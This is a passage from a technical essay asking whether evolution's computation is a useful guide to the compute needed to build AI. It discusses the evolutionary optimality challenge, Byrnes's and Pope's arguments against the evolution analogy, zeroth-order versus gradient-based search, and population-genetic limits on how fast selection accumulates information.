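A natural feature that looks wasteful to an engineer may have a purpose the engineer has missed. Bostrom and Sandberg built a test for this, the evolutionary optimality challenge, and applied it to proposals for enhancing people. They ask why, if a change would be an improvement, we have not already evolved that way. They accept three kinds of answer.

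- *Changed trade-offs.* The feature suited conditions that no longer hold. Brain growth before birth competed for scarce food and had to leave a head that could pass through the birth canal, but many people now have plenty of food and access to caesarean sections.
- *Value discordance.* Natural selection favours reproduction, and people want other things. A design can be excellent for leaving descendants and still be poor for what we want.
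- *Evolutionary restrictions.* People have tools, materials and techniques that evolution lacked. Bostrom and Sandberg advise caution with this answer, because evolution has often achieved with primitive means what engineers still cannot do with advanced technology.

Most of the listed inefficiencies fit one of these answers. Free electricity changes a trade-off, scoring candidates on intelligence replaces nature's standard with ours, and a record of failed mutations is a tool evolution did not have.

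However, the first two answers are weaker for AI than for human enhancement. They explain how a limited engineer can adapt a good design that already exists. Bostrom and Sandberg point out that fitting new wheels to a car is much easier than building one, and that a mediocre technician who could never design a BMW could still turn one into a crude rain collector. AI developers don't start with a working artificial brain to adjust. Evolution wasn't aiming at intelligence, which shows that there was room for improvement, but not that engineers can build an intelligent system in the first place.

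Where none of the three answers applies, Bostrom and Sandberg think there is some truth in the intuition that nature knows best. They cite a claim that medicine did more harm than good until about 1900, even though repairing a body should be easier than improving one. Sleep is another of their examples. It looks like lost time, and stimulants can reduce it, but it has poorly understood functions besides saving energy. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) repeats the warning that interventions in complex evolved systems often backfire. Such mistakes are less serious for AI developers than for doctors, because developers can discard a failed network and try again. They still pay for the failed attempts, and an estimate that assumes every apparent inefficiency is safe to remove omits their cost.

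### Who does the design work

All this concerns how cheaply someone could rerun evolution. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that AI developers will do something else. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the range of things people can. He defines the evolutionary picture of its development by three ingredients:

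- *Outer and inner.* People run an automated search, the outer algorithm, that finds an inner algorithm.
- *Outer as lead designer.* The search does most of the real design work, and the programmers do not understand how the result works.
- *Inner as AGI.* The inner algorithm can think without the outer one. People can answer a hard question without first having to breed for several generations.

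Byrnes argues that AGI is unlikely to come from a process with all three, though he finds two of them together plausible. If the search only adjusts a few settings in a program that people wrote, such as the number of layers in a network, people are still the lead designers. If the outer algorithm has to keep running while the system works, the system is more like a person, whose synapses keep changing as they learn. Byrnes prefers to compare a training run to a lifetime's learning, the source code to the genome, and the engineers who write the code to evolution.

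One of his reasons is that automated search suits algorithms that take little compute to run and are too complicated for people to write. An image classifier, for example, can run thousands of times a second and has to capture what trucks look like from every side. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can take weeks to run on a supercomputer but rest on a few simple principles.

Slow tests also provide little information. Byrnes expects each test to take at least weeks or months if every candidate has to learn about the world from scratch. With one pass-or-fail result a month, ten years of testing gives at most 120 bits. That is enough to choose some settings, but far too little to specify a learning algorithm that nobody has thought of. With tests this slow, programmers would examine each result, form a hypothesis and test it in small experiments. They could instead test a thousand candidates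 at once, but that would take a thousand times the computation.

He also expects a design found by automated search to run more slowly, perhaps by orders of magnitude. For example, a network that mostly multiplies matrices may end up sorting lists that way, though ordinary sorting code would be much faster. A commenter on the post replied that engineers can choose a type of network that suits their hardware, and expected a slowdown of much less than tenfold for almost any algorithm people care about.

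The same commenter took the weak record of fully automated searches as a reason to expect them to need about 10^33 operations instead of 10^28, not as a reason to rule them out. The comment gives no derivation, so these numbers are only a guess. But they show that someone can favour the route Byrnes rejects and still expect it to need eight orders of magnitude fewer operations than Cotra's figure for evolution.

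Language models pose a problem for Byrnes's claim that people invent the learning algorithms. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, an ability that no programmer wrote and that emerged from gradient descent. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised this objection in the comments. Byrnes answered that the model was only combining what its parameters already held, as a person can make sense of a banana hat without having seen one before. He thought that learning linear algebra required lasting changes to the parameters, because it takes many new ideas that build on one another. Shah suggested that a model could store the new ideas in an external memory. They agreed that much of their disagreement depended on whether an AGI could work without changing its own parameters after training.

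A character in *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, goes further than Shah, arguing that recent advances owe little to any deeper understanding of cognition and that gradient descent now does all the detailed engineering. Byrnes could accept this about what a network knows, but he claims that people design how it learns. GPT-3 makes that claim harder to accept, because its ability to learn from examples arose within one training run. Estimates of compute depend less on who designed that ability. Nobody had to train millions of separate networks and breed from the best, so Byrnes could be wrong about the designer and still be right that developers can avoid an evolutionary search.

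### Learning that dies with the learner

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, responds to the prediction that AI will suddenly become much more capable, as humans did over a short stretch of evolutionary time. He argues that the human jump came from a peculiarity in how learning works under evolution, which AI training doesn't share.

Pope supposes that a brain makes two learning updates per second and that a generation lasts 20 years. Each brain then makes about 1.2 billion updates before natural selection makes one small change to the balance of genes in the population. In most species, he argues, death then erases everything the animal learned. Human culture passes some of it on. If only one part in 10,000 survives, culture still accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution does. (Other animals also learn from each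 other, so death does not erase quite everything in their case, and his account needs human culture to be special in accumulating so much.)

AI developers have no comparable amount of lost learning to recover, because they put most of their compute into one large network and keep what it learns. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute, and Pope doubts that all the tuning of GPT-4's design and training took as much compute as the final run. If he is right, this tuning less than doubled the total. He therefore thinks AI training is more like learning within a lifetime than like evolution, though he finds even the lifetime comparison not very informative.

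Dividing 10^41 FLOP by the 1.2 billion would be a mistake, because a lifetime of learning also tests the genome that built the learner. An engineer who keeps what one network has learned avoids teaching it again, but doesn't find out whether another design would learn better. This saves a lot of compute if developers already have a good enough learning algorithm. If they still have to find one, they must compare candidates, and each comparison may require a lot of training.

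A commenter asked whether newer methods have brought the two-level structure back. Developers now train models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so a model can do a lot of reasoning for each outside correction. Someone replied in the same thread that this differs from evolution in two ways. Training can adjust a model based on the contents of its reasoning, whereas natural selection can't write an animal's experiences into its offspring's genes. The model also keeps its parameters from one chain to the next, so it never starts from nothing. They acknowledged that the first difference could shrink if developers let models reason in a form other than human language.

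Pope concludes that we have no reason to refer to evolution when forecasting the rate of AI progress, once we understand why humans advanced so suddenly and see that the cause is absent from AI development. He compares evolution to a car company run by insane space clowns who use landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers would learn nothing about their own cars from that company's explosions. This is a good reply to someone who expects AI to repeat the timing of human history. It is weaker against the argument from problem difficulty, because the clowns' cars would still show that cars can be built.

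### What a deliberate search might miss

Researchers also work by trial and error, so the contrast between blind evolution and purposeful engineering is easy to overstate. Byrnes includes this in what he calls the usual engineering approach. One commenter suggested adding a row to his comparison, comparing genomes competing over millions of generations with computer code competing over thousands of days. Better code wins customers, academic prestige or other programmers' attention. On this view, the counterpart of evolution is the whole industry. Researchers should need fewer trials than natural selection because, as Turing noted, they can trace the cause of a weakness. But their failed experiments still use compute, which a figure for the final training run leaves out.

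A deliberate search also needs a good measure of what it is aiming for. Nobody can score intelligence directly, so engineers have to choose tests that stand in for it, and a search may find candidates that pass the tests without having general ability. Byrnes gives an example that favours evolution. Suppose engineers want a system that can learn from textbooks, so they give it a biology textbook and then a quiz. The system can pass either by learning from the book or by already knowing the biology. More built-in knowledge always makes the quiz easier, which weakens the pressure to become a good learner. Evolution avoided this problem because a genome is too small to hold what an adult knows, so brains had to learn. The genome's small size may have been one of the reasons that general learning evolved, though an engineer might well see it as a handicap and remove the limit.

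The same could be true of the world in which animals evolved. Predators, prey, rivals and mates set one another problems that change as each side improves. Natural selection responds to every heritable effect on survival and reproduction, including effects that no programmer would think to score. Some general abilities may have developed because they helped with many such problems. Shulman and Bostrom's preference for an artificial environment is plausible if we know which abilities make up general intelligence and can test for them. Otherwise, a narrower environment could save computation by removing the pressures that produced those abilities.

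It is also hard to call natural selection inefficient, because it is a physical process that nobody could have replaced with a better algorithm. Programmers compare it with gradient descent as if they were choosing between two programs for the same machine. About 5 × 10^30 bacteria and other simple cells are alive today, and natural selection acts on all of them in parallel. Shulman and Bostrom note that evolution got a physically realistic environment "for free". It could waste a trillion lifetimes without using any computer time, whereas an engineer would need computer time to simulate each one.

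Some of the engineer's savings are therefore offset by computation that evolution never needed. If simulating the worms' surroundings takes the full 10^48 FLOP, the engineer must save seven orders of magnitude just to get back to Cotra's figure. Developers can avoid this extra computation by training on tasks that need no simulated world, such as predicting human text. But they are then no longer rerunning evolution, so they need some other reason to think that the computation evolution used is a guide to how much they will need.

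## The mathematics of searching with and without gradients

Developers who train networks on human text can also use gradients to guide the search. For some well-defined problems, mathematicians have calculated that a search using only scores can need up to about *d* times as many steps as one using gradients, where *d* is the number of parameters. For a network with a billion parameters, that would be up to about a billion times as many steps, but the calculation rests on assumptions that often fail.

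### What a gradient costs

Suppose a network has *d* = 10^9 parameters. Running it once on a fragment of text takes about 2 × 10^9 FLOP, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Estimating the gradient by finite differences, which means nudging each parameter in turn and rerunning the network, takes *d* + 1 runs, or about 2 × 10^18 FLOP.

Backpropagation takes far less computation than finite differences because it reuses its intermediate results. Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, gives the general result, which dates from the early 1980s. If a function is a sequence of differentiable operations, a program can compute all its partial derivatives with at most four times the computation needed to evaluate the function. For the billion-parameter network, that is at most 8 × 10^9 FLOP, and finite differences need at least 250 million times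 as many.

Backpropagation needs more memory than a search that uses only scores, because the computer must store the intermediate results of running the model. Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* that backpropagation used up to twelve times the memory needed to run the model. On one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, they could train a model of 2.7 billion parameters with backpropagation and one of 30 billion using scores alone.

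### Estimating a gradient from scores

A search can also estimate the gradient from far fewer than *d* + 1 runs. Methods that use only scores, known as *zeroth-order* methods, include evolution strategies, which are evolutionary algorithms that change all the parameters at random and then move towards the changes that scored well.

Let *f*(θ) be the error of a network with parameters θ. The algorithm draws *n* random directions ε₁ to εₙ, each a list of *d* independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. It tries a step of size σ in each direction and estimates the gradient as

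*ĝ* = (1/*n*) × the sum over all *i* of [*f*(θ + σεᵢ) − *f*(θ)] / σ × εᵢ

Each direction therefore gets a weight proportional to the change in error it produced. The algorithm moves the parameters in the opposite direction to *ĝ* to reduce the error.

The two-parameter network from the first section shows how this differs from keeping the best candidate. The parent had parameters (1, 2) and an error of 16. The four candidates changed the parameters by (0.3, −0.1), (−0.2, 0.4), (0.2, 0.3) and (−0.1, −0.3), and the error changed by about −3.5, +0.6, −5.5 and +4.0. If we multiply each change in the parameters by the resulting fall in error and average the results, we get a direction proportional to (2.7, 2.2). This is about 13 degrees from the direction of steepest improvement, (16, 8). The best candidate's direction, (0.2, 0.3), is 30 degrees from it. The average is better partly because it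 also uses the candidates that increased the error. For example, the fourth candidate lowered both parameters and the error rose, which is evidence for raising them.

The estimate works because, for small σ, the change in error divided by σ is close to the slope along the direction tried. If *g* is the gradient, the slope along ε is the sum of each component of *g* times the matching component of ε. The algorithm then multiplies this slope by ε. In the result for any one parameter, the term containing that parameter's component of *g* is multiplied by the square of its random number, which averages 1, so the term averages to the correct component. Every other term contains the product of two independent random numbers, which averages 0. The average over infinitely many directions is therefore the gradient, but with few directions the unwanted terms do not cancel and the estimate is noisy.

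With a larger σ, the method estimates the gradient of a smoothed version of *f*, whose value at each point is the average error over random steps from that point. Nesterov shows that this smoothed function has a gradient even where *f* has a sharp corner.

### How the number of parameters slows the search

The unwanted terms make the estimate much too long. Malladi and colleagues calculate that, for small σ, its squared length averages (*d* + *n* − 1)/*n* times that of the true gradient. With a billion parameters and one direction, the ratio is a billion.

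A long, noisy estimate forces the algorithm to take small steps. Suppose the slope of the error changes by at most ℓ per unit of distance, and the algorithm moves η times the estimate. The expected change in error is then at most

−η × (length of *g*)² + ½ × ℓ × η² × (average squared length of *ĝ*)

With the exact gradient, the best step size is 1/ℓ. If the estimate's squared length is a billion times the exact gradient's, both the best step size and the guaranteed improvement per step are a billion times smaller. Using thirty directions reduces this factor to about 33 million, but each step then needs thirty times as many runs, so the total number of runs is about the same.

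Nesterov turned this reasoning into guarantees for convex functions, which are bowl-shaped, so any local minimum is also the lowest point overall. If the slope also changes gradually, the random search needs at most on the order of *d* times as many steps as ordinary gradient descent. If the function has sharp corners, the same factor applies when the algorithm can obtain the exact slope along each random direction. If it must estimate slopes from differences in score, the guaranteed factor rises to the order of *d*². The published version, *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions* (2017), which he wrote with Vladimir Spokoiny, keeps the main conclusion that such methods usually need at most *d* times more steps. A neural network's error is not convex, and for non-convex functions Nesterov's bounds cover only the time to reach a point where the slope is close to zero, which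 may be a poor solution.

Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, studied convex problems in which each score depends on a random example, as in machine learning. They assumed a bounded search region and gradients of limited size. To get within a distance *e* of the lowest possible error, a gradient method needs on the order of 1/*e*² steps. With *d* parameters, a method that can score two parameter settings on the same example needs about *d*/*e*². If it gets only one noisy score per example, it can need *d*²/*e*² or more. With *e* = 0.01 and a billion parameters, and ignoring constants, these come to 10^4, 10^13 and 10^22 steps. The 10^13 figure requires scoring two settings on the same example, which natural selection can rarely do because no two animals live through the same events.

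They also proved that no algorithm that uses only scores, including any evolutionary algorithm, can avoid the factor of *d* on every problem of this kind. Their proof uses a problem in which each parameter should move either up or down, the correct choices are unrelated, and noise obscures all of them. A search must then learn *d* separate facts, and it learns them slowly from scores. The theorem does not rule out that problems with fewer facts to learn are easier.

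Duchi and colleagues point out that if each component of the gradient took as much computation as one score, the two kinds of search would take the same amount overall. The advantage of gradients in these theorems therefore comes from backpropagation, which supplies all *d* components with the computation of a few runs, so it disappears where backpropagation doesn't work.

### A billion parameters and thirty directions

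Measuring the slope along 30 random directions gives very little information about a gradient with a billion components. Even if every measurement is perfect, the best estimate is the part of the gradient that lies in the 30-dimensional space the directions span. In *d* dimensions, a random direction captures on average 1/*d* of the gradient's squared length, so 30 capture 3 × 10^-8 of it. With *n* directions, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about the square root of *n*/*d*, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. For 30 directions the cosine is about 0.00017, which corresponds to an angle of 89.99 degrees. Raising it to 0.5 would take 250 million directions.

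A step along this estimate goes about 5,800 units sideways for every unit in the right direction. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026), the same calculation gives about 15,000 to 1 for a language model with seven billion parameters and thirty directions, yet the models in the paper's experiments improved.

This is possible because moving sideways does little harm if the error hardly changes in those directions. The slope at right angles to the gradient is zero, so sideways movement can raise the error only through curvature. If the error depends on just 100 of the billion directions, almost all of the sideways movement has no effect. Within those 100 directions, the estimate has a cosine of about 0.48 with the gradient, which is good enough for rapid progress.

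Malladi and colleagues make this precise with the *effective rank*, the sum of the curvatures in all directions divided by the largest of them. If 100 directions have equal curvature and the rest are flat, the effective rank is 100. They prove that if the effective rank is at most *r* in the region around the current parameters, the slowdown per step is on the order of *r*/*n* and does not depend on *d*. The other directions have to be very flat, though. If each of the remaining billion had one-millionth of the curvature of the first 100, the effective rank would rise from 100 to 1,100.

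Evidence for a low effective rank is mostly indirect. Measuring it for a large language model would have taken too much computation, so Malladi and colleagues relied on studies of other networks and on earlier findings that developers can adapt a language model by adjusting fewer than 200 numbers. Their own experiments fit the theory in one respect, because training fewer parameters was not much faster. Their method also needed tens to hundreds of times as many steps as backpropagation, whereas a slowdown by a factor of *d* would have meant billions of times as many.

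Dailey and colleagues found that training can succeed even when all thirty altered models score worse than their parent. In a space with billions of dimensions, random steps have almost the same length, so curvature lowers all the scores by a similar amount. The algorithm subtracts the average score, and the remaining differences show which directions were less bad. Averaging the directions then produces a much shorter step. With the settings they used, curvature lowers the score about 1/120 as much for this step as for a typical trial step, while the useful part of the step stays the same size. In their own model, the expected step still follows the gradient, so the method is closer to gradient descent with a lot of harmless noise than to the new kind of optimization they call it.

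All of this concerns fine-tuning, in which developers adapt a model that backpropagation has already trained. Malladi and colleagues assume in their theory that the model has in effect already been trained on the task, and their method worked only when they phrased the task in a way that resembled the model's earlier training. A random network may not have an error surface that is as easy to search, and evolution had no pre-trained brain to start from. Small populations can improve a pre-trained language model, but this is little evidence that a search without gradients could have produced the model with a similar amount of computation.

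### Where gradients are missing

Some scores change only in jumps. A small change to a network's weights usually doesn't change how many questions it answers correctly, so the gradient of that score is zero almost everywhere. Discrete choices, such as between ten layers and eleven or between two letters of DNA, have no gradient.

Random perturbations can produce a usable slope for a score that jumps. Suppose a network answers a question correctly only if one parameter is above 0, and the parameter is now at −1. Raising the parameter to −0.9 leaves the raw score at zero. But if the algorithm adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the same change raises the chance of a correct answer from 16% to 18%. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) proves that, for many functions with jumps, the slope estimated from perturbations approaches the ordinary gradient as the number of parameters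 grows, provided that the perturbations shrink fast enough. The paper also describes training a language model from scratch using only whole-number arithmetic. This is a partial exception to the method's restriction to fine-tuning, but it was feasible only with large populations.

Developers often get better results by replacing a score that changes in jumps with one that changes smoothly. Malladi and colleagues used a zeroth-order method to train a model to classify questions. The model's accuracy was 32% without training, 68.6% when they trained it to maximize accuracy directly, and 94.3% when they used the same method to maximize the probability it gave to the right answer.

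A different difficulty arises when the score comes only at the end. A language model may choose a thousand words before a grader marks its answer right or wrong, and backpropagation can't compute gradients through the grader and the random word choices. Developers usually work around this by sampling several answers and using backpropagation to make the words in the better ones more likely. Backpropagation can compute how to make each word more likely, but the algorithm still has to learn by trial and error which words helped.

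Evolution strategies can avoid assigning credit to individual words, because they perturb the model's parameters and need only one score for each altered model. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) reports fine-tuning models with several billion parameters this way, using thirty perturbations at a time. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, note that one perturbation can be enough when the score is smooth, while right-or-wrong scores often seemed to need about thirty. They attribute most of this gap to how the scores are designed and rescaled, and they improved several models with a population of two by turning the rescaling off. With right-or-wrong scores, however, two candidates still often tie, and a tie gives the search no direction.

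### Where gradients exist but mislead

A program may be differentiable and still have a useless gradient. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, studied systems that apply the same rule many times, such as a physics simulation that advances in small steps. A parameter's effect on the final result includes a product with one factor for each later step. Chaotic systems magnify small differences. If every step magnifies them by 10%, then 400 steps magnify them by 1.1^400, or about 4 × 10^16. If every step shrinks them by 10%, they almost disappear.

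In one experiment, researchers tried to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk by backpropagating through 400 steps of physics. No setting they tried produced a useful gait, and limiting the size of the gradients didn't help. Cutting the calculation into shorter stretches worked, but only for a narrow range of lengths. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that does not differentiate through the physics, easily outperformed all of these attempts.

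The gradient fails here because it describes a slope too local to be useful. In a wide bowl covered in ripples 0.1 high and very close together, the ripples' slopes may reach 100 where the bowl's own slope is only 0.1, so the exact gradient depends almost entirely on the ripples. An evolution strategy compares scores at points farther apart. However close together the ripples are, they change each score by at most 0.1 up or down, so they can't dominate the estimate.

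Metz and colleagues note that, in theory, searching without gradients is less efficient by a factor of *d*, the number of parameters, so the choice between the two methods depends on how fast the noise in the gradient grows. As a rough illustration, if the variance of a backpropagated gradient grows by a factor of 1.1² per step, it grows a billionfold in about 110 steps. For longer simulations, the zeroth-order estimate could be more accurate even with a billion parameters.

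Engineers can often avoid chaos by choosing a different system. Designers of recurrent networks, which process a sequence by applying the same rule at each position, developed versions that keep gradients from growing or shrinking too quickly. But *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (2021) proves that gradients must diverge in a recurrent network whose behaviour is chaotic, so a network designed to rule out exploding gradients can't reproduce chaos. This may hardly matter for language, but someone who needs realistic collisions between solid objects can't switch to a less chaotic system.

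The same difficulty arises when people search for a learning algorithm, because improving one by gradient descent requires differentiating through the whole learning process. Metz and colleagues did this with a small network that controlled the training of another network. For some settings the gradients were well behaved, but for others their variance grew exponentially with the length of training. The factor of *d* is therefore most secure for adjusting the parameters of one network and much less so for the outer search for a learning algorithm, which corresponds to evolution if we compare training to a lifetime's learning.

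A gradient can also be accurate and well behaved but lead away from the goal. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who work on evolutionary algorithms, illustrated this with a simulated robot in a maze. If the robot is scored on how close it gets to the exit, a dead end beside the exit scores well, while the route out may begin by going the other way. Such an objective is called *deceptive* because improving the score takes the search further from a solution. Better gradients don't help, since they only get the robot into the dead end sooner.

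Their alternative, *novelty search*, records where earlier robots finished and favours new robots that finish somewhere different, regardless of how close they are to the exit. Once robots have finished in all the places that are easy to reach, including the dead ends, later ones can finish somewhere new only by going farther, and eventually one gets out. In a hard maze, novelty search succeeded in nearly every run, while the search that rewarded closeness to the exit usually failed.

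Novelty search's success in mazes is a reason to doubt that aiming directly at intelligence always saves effort, since the ancestors of intelligent animals may not have scored well on any test of intelligence. But a maze has few places to finish, while a space of billion-parameter networks contains vastly more novel but useless behaviours than a search could try. Unlike novelty search, natural selection removes most new variants, though it maintains many ways of life at once and so may keep lineages that a search for intelligence would discard.

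### Why the saving cannot be taken off evolution's total

It isn't clear what value of *d* to use if we apply these results to Cotra's 10^41 FLOP, treating evolution as a zeroth-order search and dividing by *d* to estimate what a gradient method would need. The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 letters, which would give about 3 × 10^31 FLOP. The brain has very roughly 10^14 synapses, which would give 10^27. If only 200 directions matter, the result is 5 × 10^38. The theorems give no basis for choosing among these values, because each compares two algorithms that minimize the same function of the same parameters, and evolution and AI training differ in both.

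The total of 10^41 also measures the activity of nervous systems, not the number of scores. Many of these nervous systems learned during their lifetimes, and nobody knows how close that learning came to using gradients. If it came close, the total already includes part of the saving from gradients. Natural selection may also not be a pure zeroth-order search in every respect, since biologists can describe it under some conditions as climbing a gradient of fitness.

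Developers also could not have run evolution's search with backpropagation, because DNA changes in discrete steps, reproductive success is known only late in life, and a life is a very long chain of events in which small differences can grow. To use gradients, they had to pick a different problem, with continuous parameters and a smooth error that they can measure after every word. A network trained on that problem may need far less computation than evolution used, but showing this would require knowing how hard the new problem is, and the theorems only compare algorithms on a fixed problem.

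## How fast natural selection accumulates useful information

Evolution strategies are algorithms designed for computers, so their speed is only indirect evidence about natural selection. But a living population does something similar, because its average traits shift in a direction that depends on how each trait affects fitness.

### The gradient a population follows

The biologist Russell Lande put this into an equation in 1979, in a paper on how brain size and body size evolve together:

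change in the mean traits = **G** × β

The selection gradient, β, gives how steeply the logarithm of the population's average fitness rises with the mean of each trait when the other traits stay the same. The genetic covariance matrix, **G**, gives how much heritable variation there is in each trait and how much the traits vary together.

Suppose brain size and body size each have a heritable variance of 1 in some unit. Learning pays, so the gradient for brain size is +0.10, but food is scarce, so the gradient for body size is −0.12. If separate genes controlled the two traits, the average brain would grow by 0.10 per generation and the average body would shrink by 0.12. But suppose most of the genes that enlarge one also enlarge the other, which gives a covariance of 0.9. The changes are then:

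- brain size: 1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × (−0.12) = −0.008
- body size: 0.9 × 0.10 + 1 × (−0.12) = −0.030

Brains get slightly smaller even though selection favours larger ones. Average fitness still rises, but only by about 0.3% per generation, compared with 2.4% if the traits were independent.

So selection does follow a gradient, but the available heritable variation changes the direction and size of the population's response. A population cannot respond in a direction in which it has no heritable variation, however steep the slope. A thousand individuals can differ in at most 999 independent directions, which is few compared with a genome of billions of letters. The equation also assumes that traits vary roughly along a bell curve, and it predicts only the next generation, because selection and mutation change **G**.

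### When random mutation amounts to gradient descent

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved a related result to Lande's equation for populations, but for a single neural network. Their procedure adds a small random number, with standard deviation σ, to every parameter and keeps the altered network unless its error has risen. As σ approaches zero, the parameters drift by about 0.4σ per trial in the direction gradient descent would take, plus random noise. If the procedure also sometimes accepts a worse network, with a probability that is lower for larger increases in error, the drift becomes proportional to the size of the gradient, as in ordinary gradient descent.

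They tested this by training a network with 90 parameters to reproduce a sine wave. Single runs strayed from the path of gradient descent, but the average of 1,000 runs stayed close to it. So did the average of 100 runs with a network of eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters.

The result describes the path the parameters take, not the computation needed to follow it. With 7,489 parameters, the noise in each trial is about 150 times as long as the drift. Mutations must also be small enough for the slope to outweigh the curvature of the error. If the error curves equally in all *d* directions, σ must shrink in proportion to 1/*d*, and progress per trial shrinks with it. The factor-of-*d* slowdown in the theorems on zeroth-order search therefore applies here too.

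People who compare AI training with evolution disagree about what such equivalences mean. In favour of the equivalences, selection does push systematically up the local slope, and the gradient methods developers use also differ from one another in step size and noise. But the proof assumes a fixed error function and tiny continuous mutations, while real environments change and DNA changes in whole letters. Real populations also split into lineages that evolve in different directions. Whitelam and colleagues themselves exclude schemes in which networks in a population interact or mutations alter a network's structure, since those do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

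A more important objection for forecasts is that the proof compares two ways of adjusting the same parameters, so it cannot show whether a training run corresponds to evolution or to learning within a lifetime.

### Limits in bits per generation

Population geneticists have also tried to measure selection's speed in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely possibilities. If all four DNA letters would be equally likely at a site without selection, and selection reliably leaves one particular letter there, it has added two bits.

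Motoo Kimura made an early estimate in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). When a better gene replaces a worse one, carriers of the worse one leave fewer descendants, and Kimura showed that the information gained is proportional to this loss of fitness. His value for the loss, 0.199, gives about 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that animals had accumulated about 10^8 bits in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period.

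*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates a limit that Worden derived in 1995. If each pair of parents has *N* offspring, a species can gain at most about log₂(*N*/2) bits of information per generation over the long run, or one bit for four offspring and two bits for eight. Worden counts information in the organisms, not in their DNA, so a species with only blue eyes has one bit more than a species split evenly between blue and brown. The limit covers all traits together, so only part of the gain can go to the brain. Worden acknowledges that his proof was not rigorous.

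The human genome can hold 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes, at two bits per letter. Worden estimates that our ancestors have lived through about 100 million generations since the Cambrian. At one bit per generation, selection could have specified at most 10^8 bits in that time, or 12.5 megabytes, which is less than 2% of the genome's capacity and matches Kimura's total. Some of the rest came from earlier life, and much of the sequence may be close to random.

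The physicist David MacKay reached a far higher figure with a model published in 1999 and again in a 2003 textbook. In his model, a genome is a string of *G* bits, each either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is its number of good bits. In each generation, the population doubles and then the less fit half dies. If variation comes only from mutation, the population gains up to about one bit per generation. If parents also recombine their genomes, it gains on the order of the square root of *G* bits per generation.

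For a 750-megabyte genome, that square root is about 77,000. Random genomes of this size have 3 × 10^9 good bits on average, with a standard deviation of about 39,000. Removing the lower half of a bell curve raises its mean by 0.8 standard deviations, so the first round of selection adds about 31,000 good bits. Recombination then shuffles the survivors' genomes, which restores most of the spread for the next round. At that rate, replacing the remaining three billion bad bits would take roughly 100,000 generations instead of billions.

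Worden thinks the model doesn't apply to any living species because of its assumption about fitness. A protein doesn't work a little better with each correct letter, and a chain of chemical reactions fails if any one of its enzymes does. He gives the example of a new sense organ that needs 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. If it evolves in ten stages of four bits each, and each stage takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population, the whole organ takes about 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation.

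That example assumes the stages spread one after another. In a sexual population, several useful variants can spread at once and end up in the same descendants. If all ten stages spread this way, the organ would evolve in 130 generations, at a rate of 0.3 bits per generation. This isn't always possible, since a later stage may be useless without an earlier one. MacKay's assumption is therefore most plausible for traits such as height, which thousands of genes each affect slightly, and least plausible for the evolution of a new organ.

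Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) proved a more general limit in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They measure information by how far selection changes the probabilities of different evolutionary outcomes from what they would be without selection. The gain per generation is at most the population size times a measure of the variation in fitness, doubled if selection acts on both parents. For 10,000 sexually reproducing individuals whose fitness has a standard deviation of 10%, the measure of variation is about 0.0072, so with selection on both parents the limit is about 144 bits per generation. The population may gain much less, but one bit per generation is not a universal limit.

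They also explain why the older limits were so low. In a population of 100, a new variant with no effect on fitness has a 1% chance of eventually taking over. If only its carriers can reproduce, it takes over at once, and selection adds log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, at a rate of one bit per unit of fitness variation. Much weaker selection that only doubles the variant's chance, to 2%, adds less than a hundredth of a bit. But when selection is very weak, its rate can reach 100 bits per unit of variation, because little of the variation goes into making the variant spread faster than necessary. Kimura and Worden got the lower rate because they ignored chance in their calculations.

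Selection also has to preserve what it has gained. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, an online essay that defends the limit of one bit for mammals, puts copying errors at about one per hundred million letters per generation. It argues that removing each harmful error takes a death, so most selection goes into repair. That reasoning fits strong selection, but Hledík and colleagues simulated weak selection on 1,000 genes in a population of 40 and found that it maintained 88 bits. Per unit of fitness variation, that was about fifty times what strong selection could have preserved at the same mutation rate.

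The limits therefore depend on what one counts and on how genes combine, and biologists still have no agreed measure. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) proposes another measure, but makes only a prima facie case for it. Conclusions that rely on a limit of one bit per generation therefore need caution. Worden assumes a limit of a tenth of a bit per generation for the nervous system, and infers that at most a few percent of the human brain's design is less than two million years old. At twenty years per generation, his assumption allows only 10,000 new bits in that time, little more than a kilobyte. The more general limit does not require the recent changes to be that small.

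### Why bits gained are not FLOP spent

Combining these rates with Cotra's estimate gives a rough figure for the compute evolution used per bit, but an engineer would not have to use the same amount. If we spread 10^41 FLOP evenly over 100 million generations, each generation gets 10^33 FLOP. A bit then takes 10^33 FLOP at one bit per generation, or about 3 × 10^28 FLOP at MacKay's initial rate of 31,000 bits per generation.

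Bits measure how far a search has narrowed the possibilities, while FLOP measure the computation it used. The answer to a yes-or-no question gives at most one bit, however long it takes to arrive. Bacteria gain information through natural selection, but they have no neurons, so they add nothing to Cotra's FLOP total. That total also covers all animals, most of which are worms, whereas the 100 million generations and the bits are for one line of descent.

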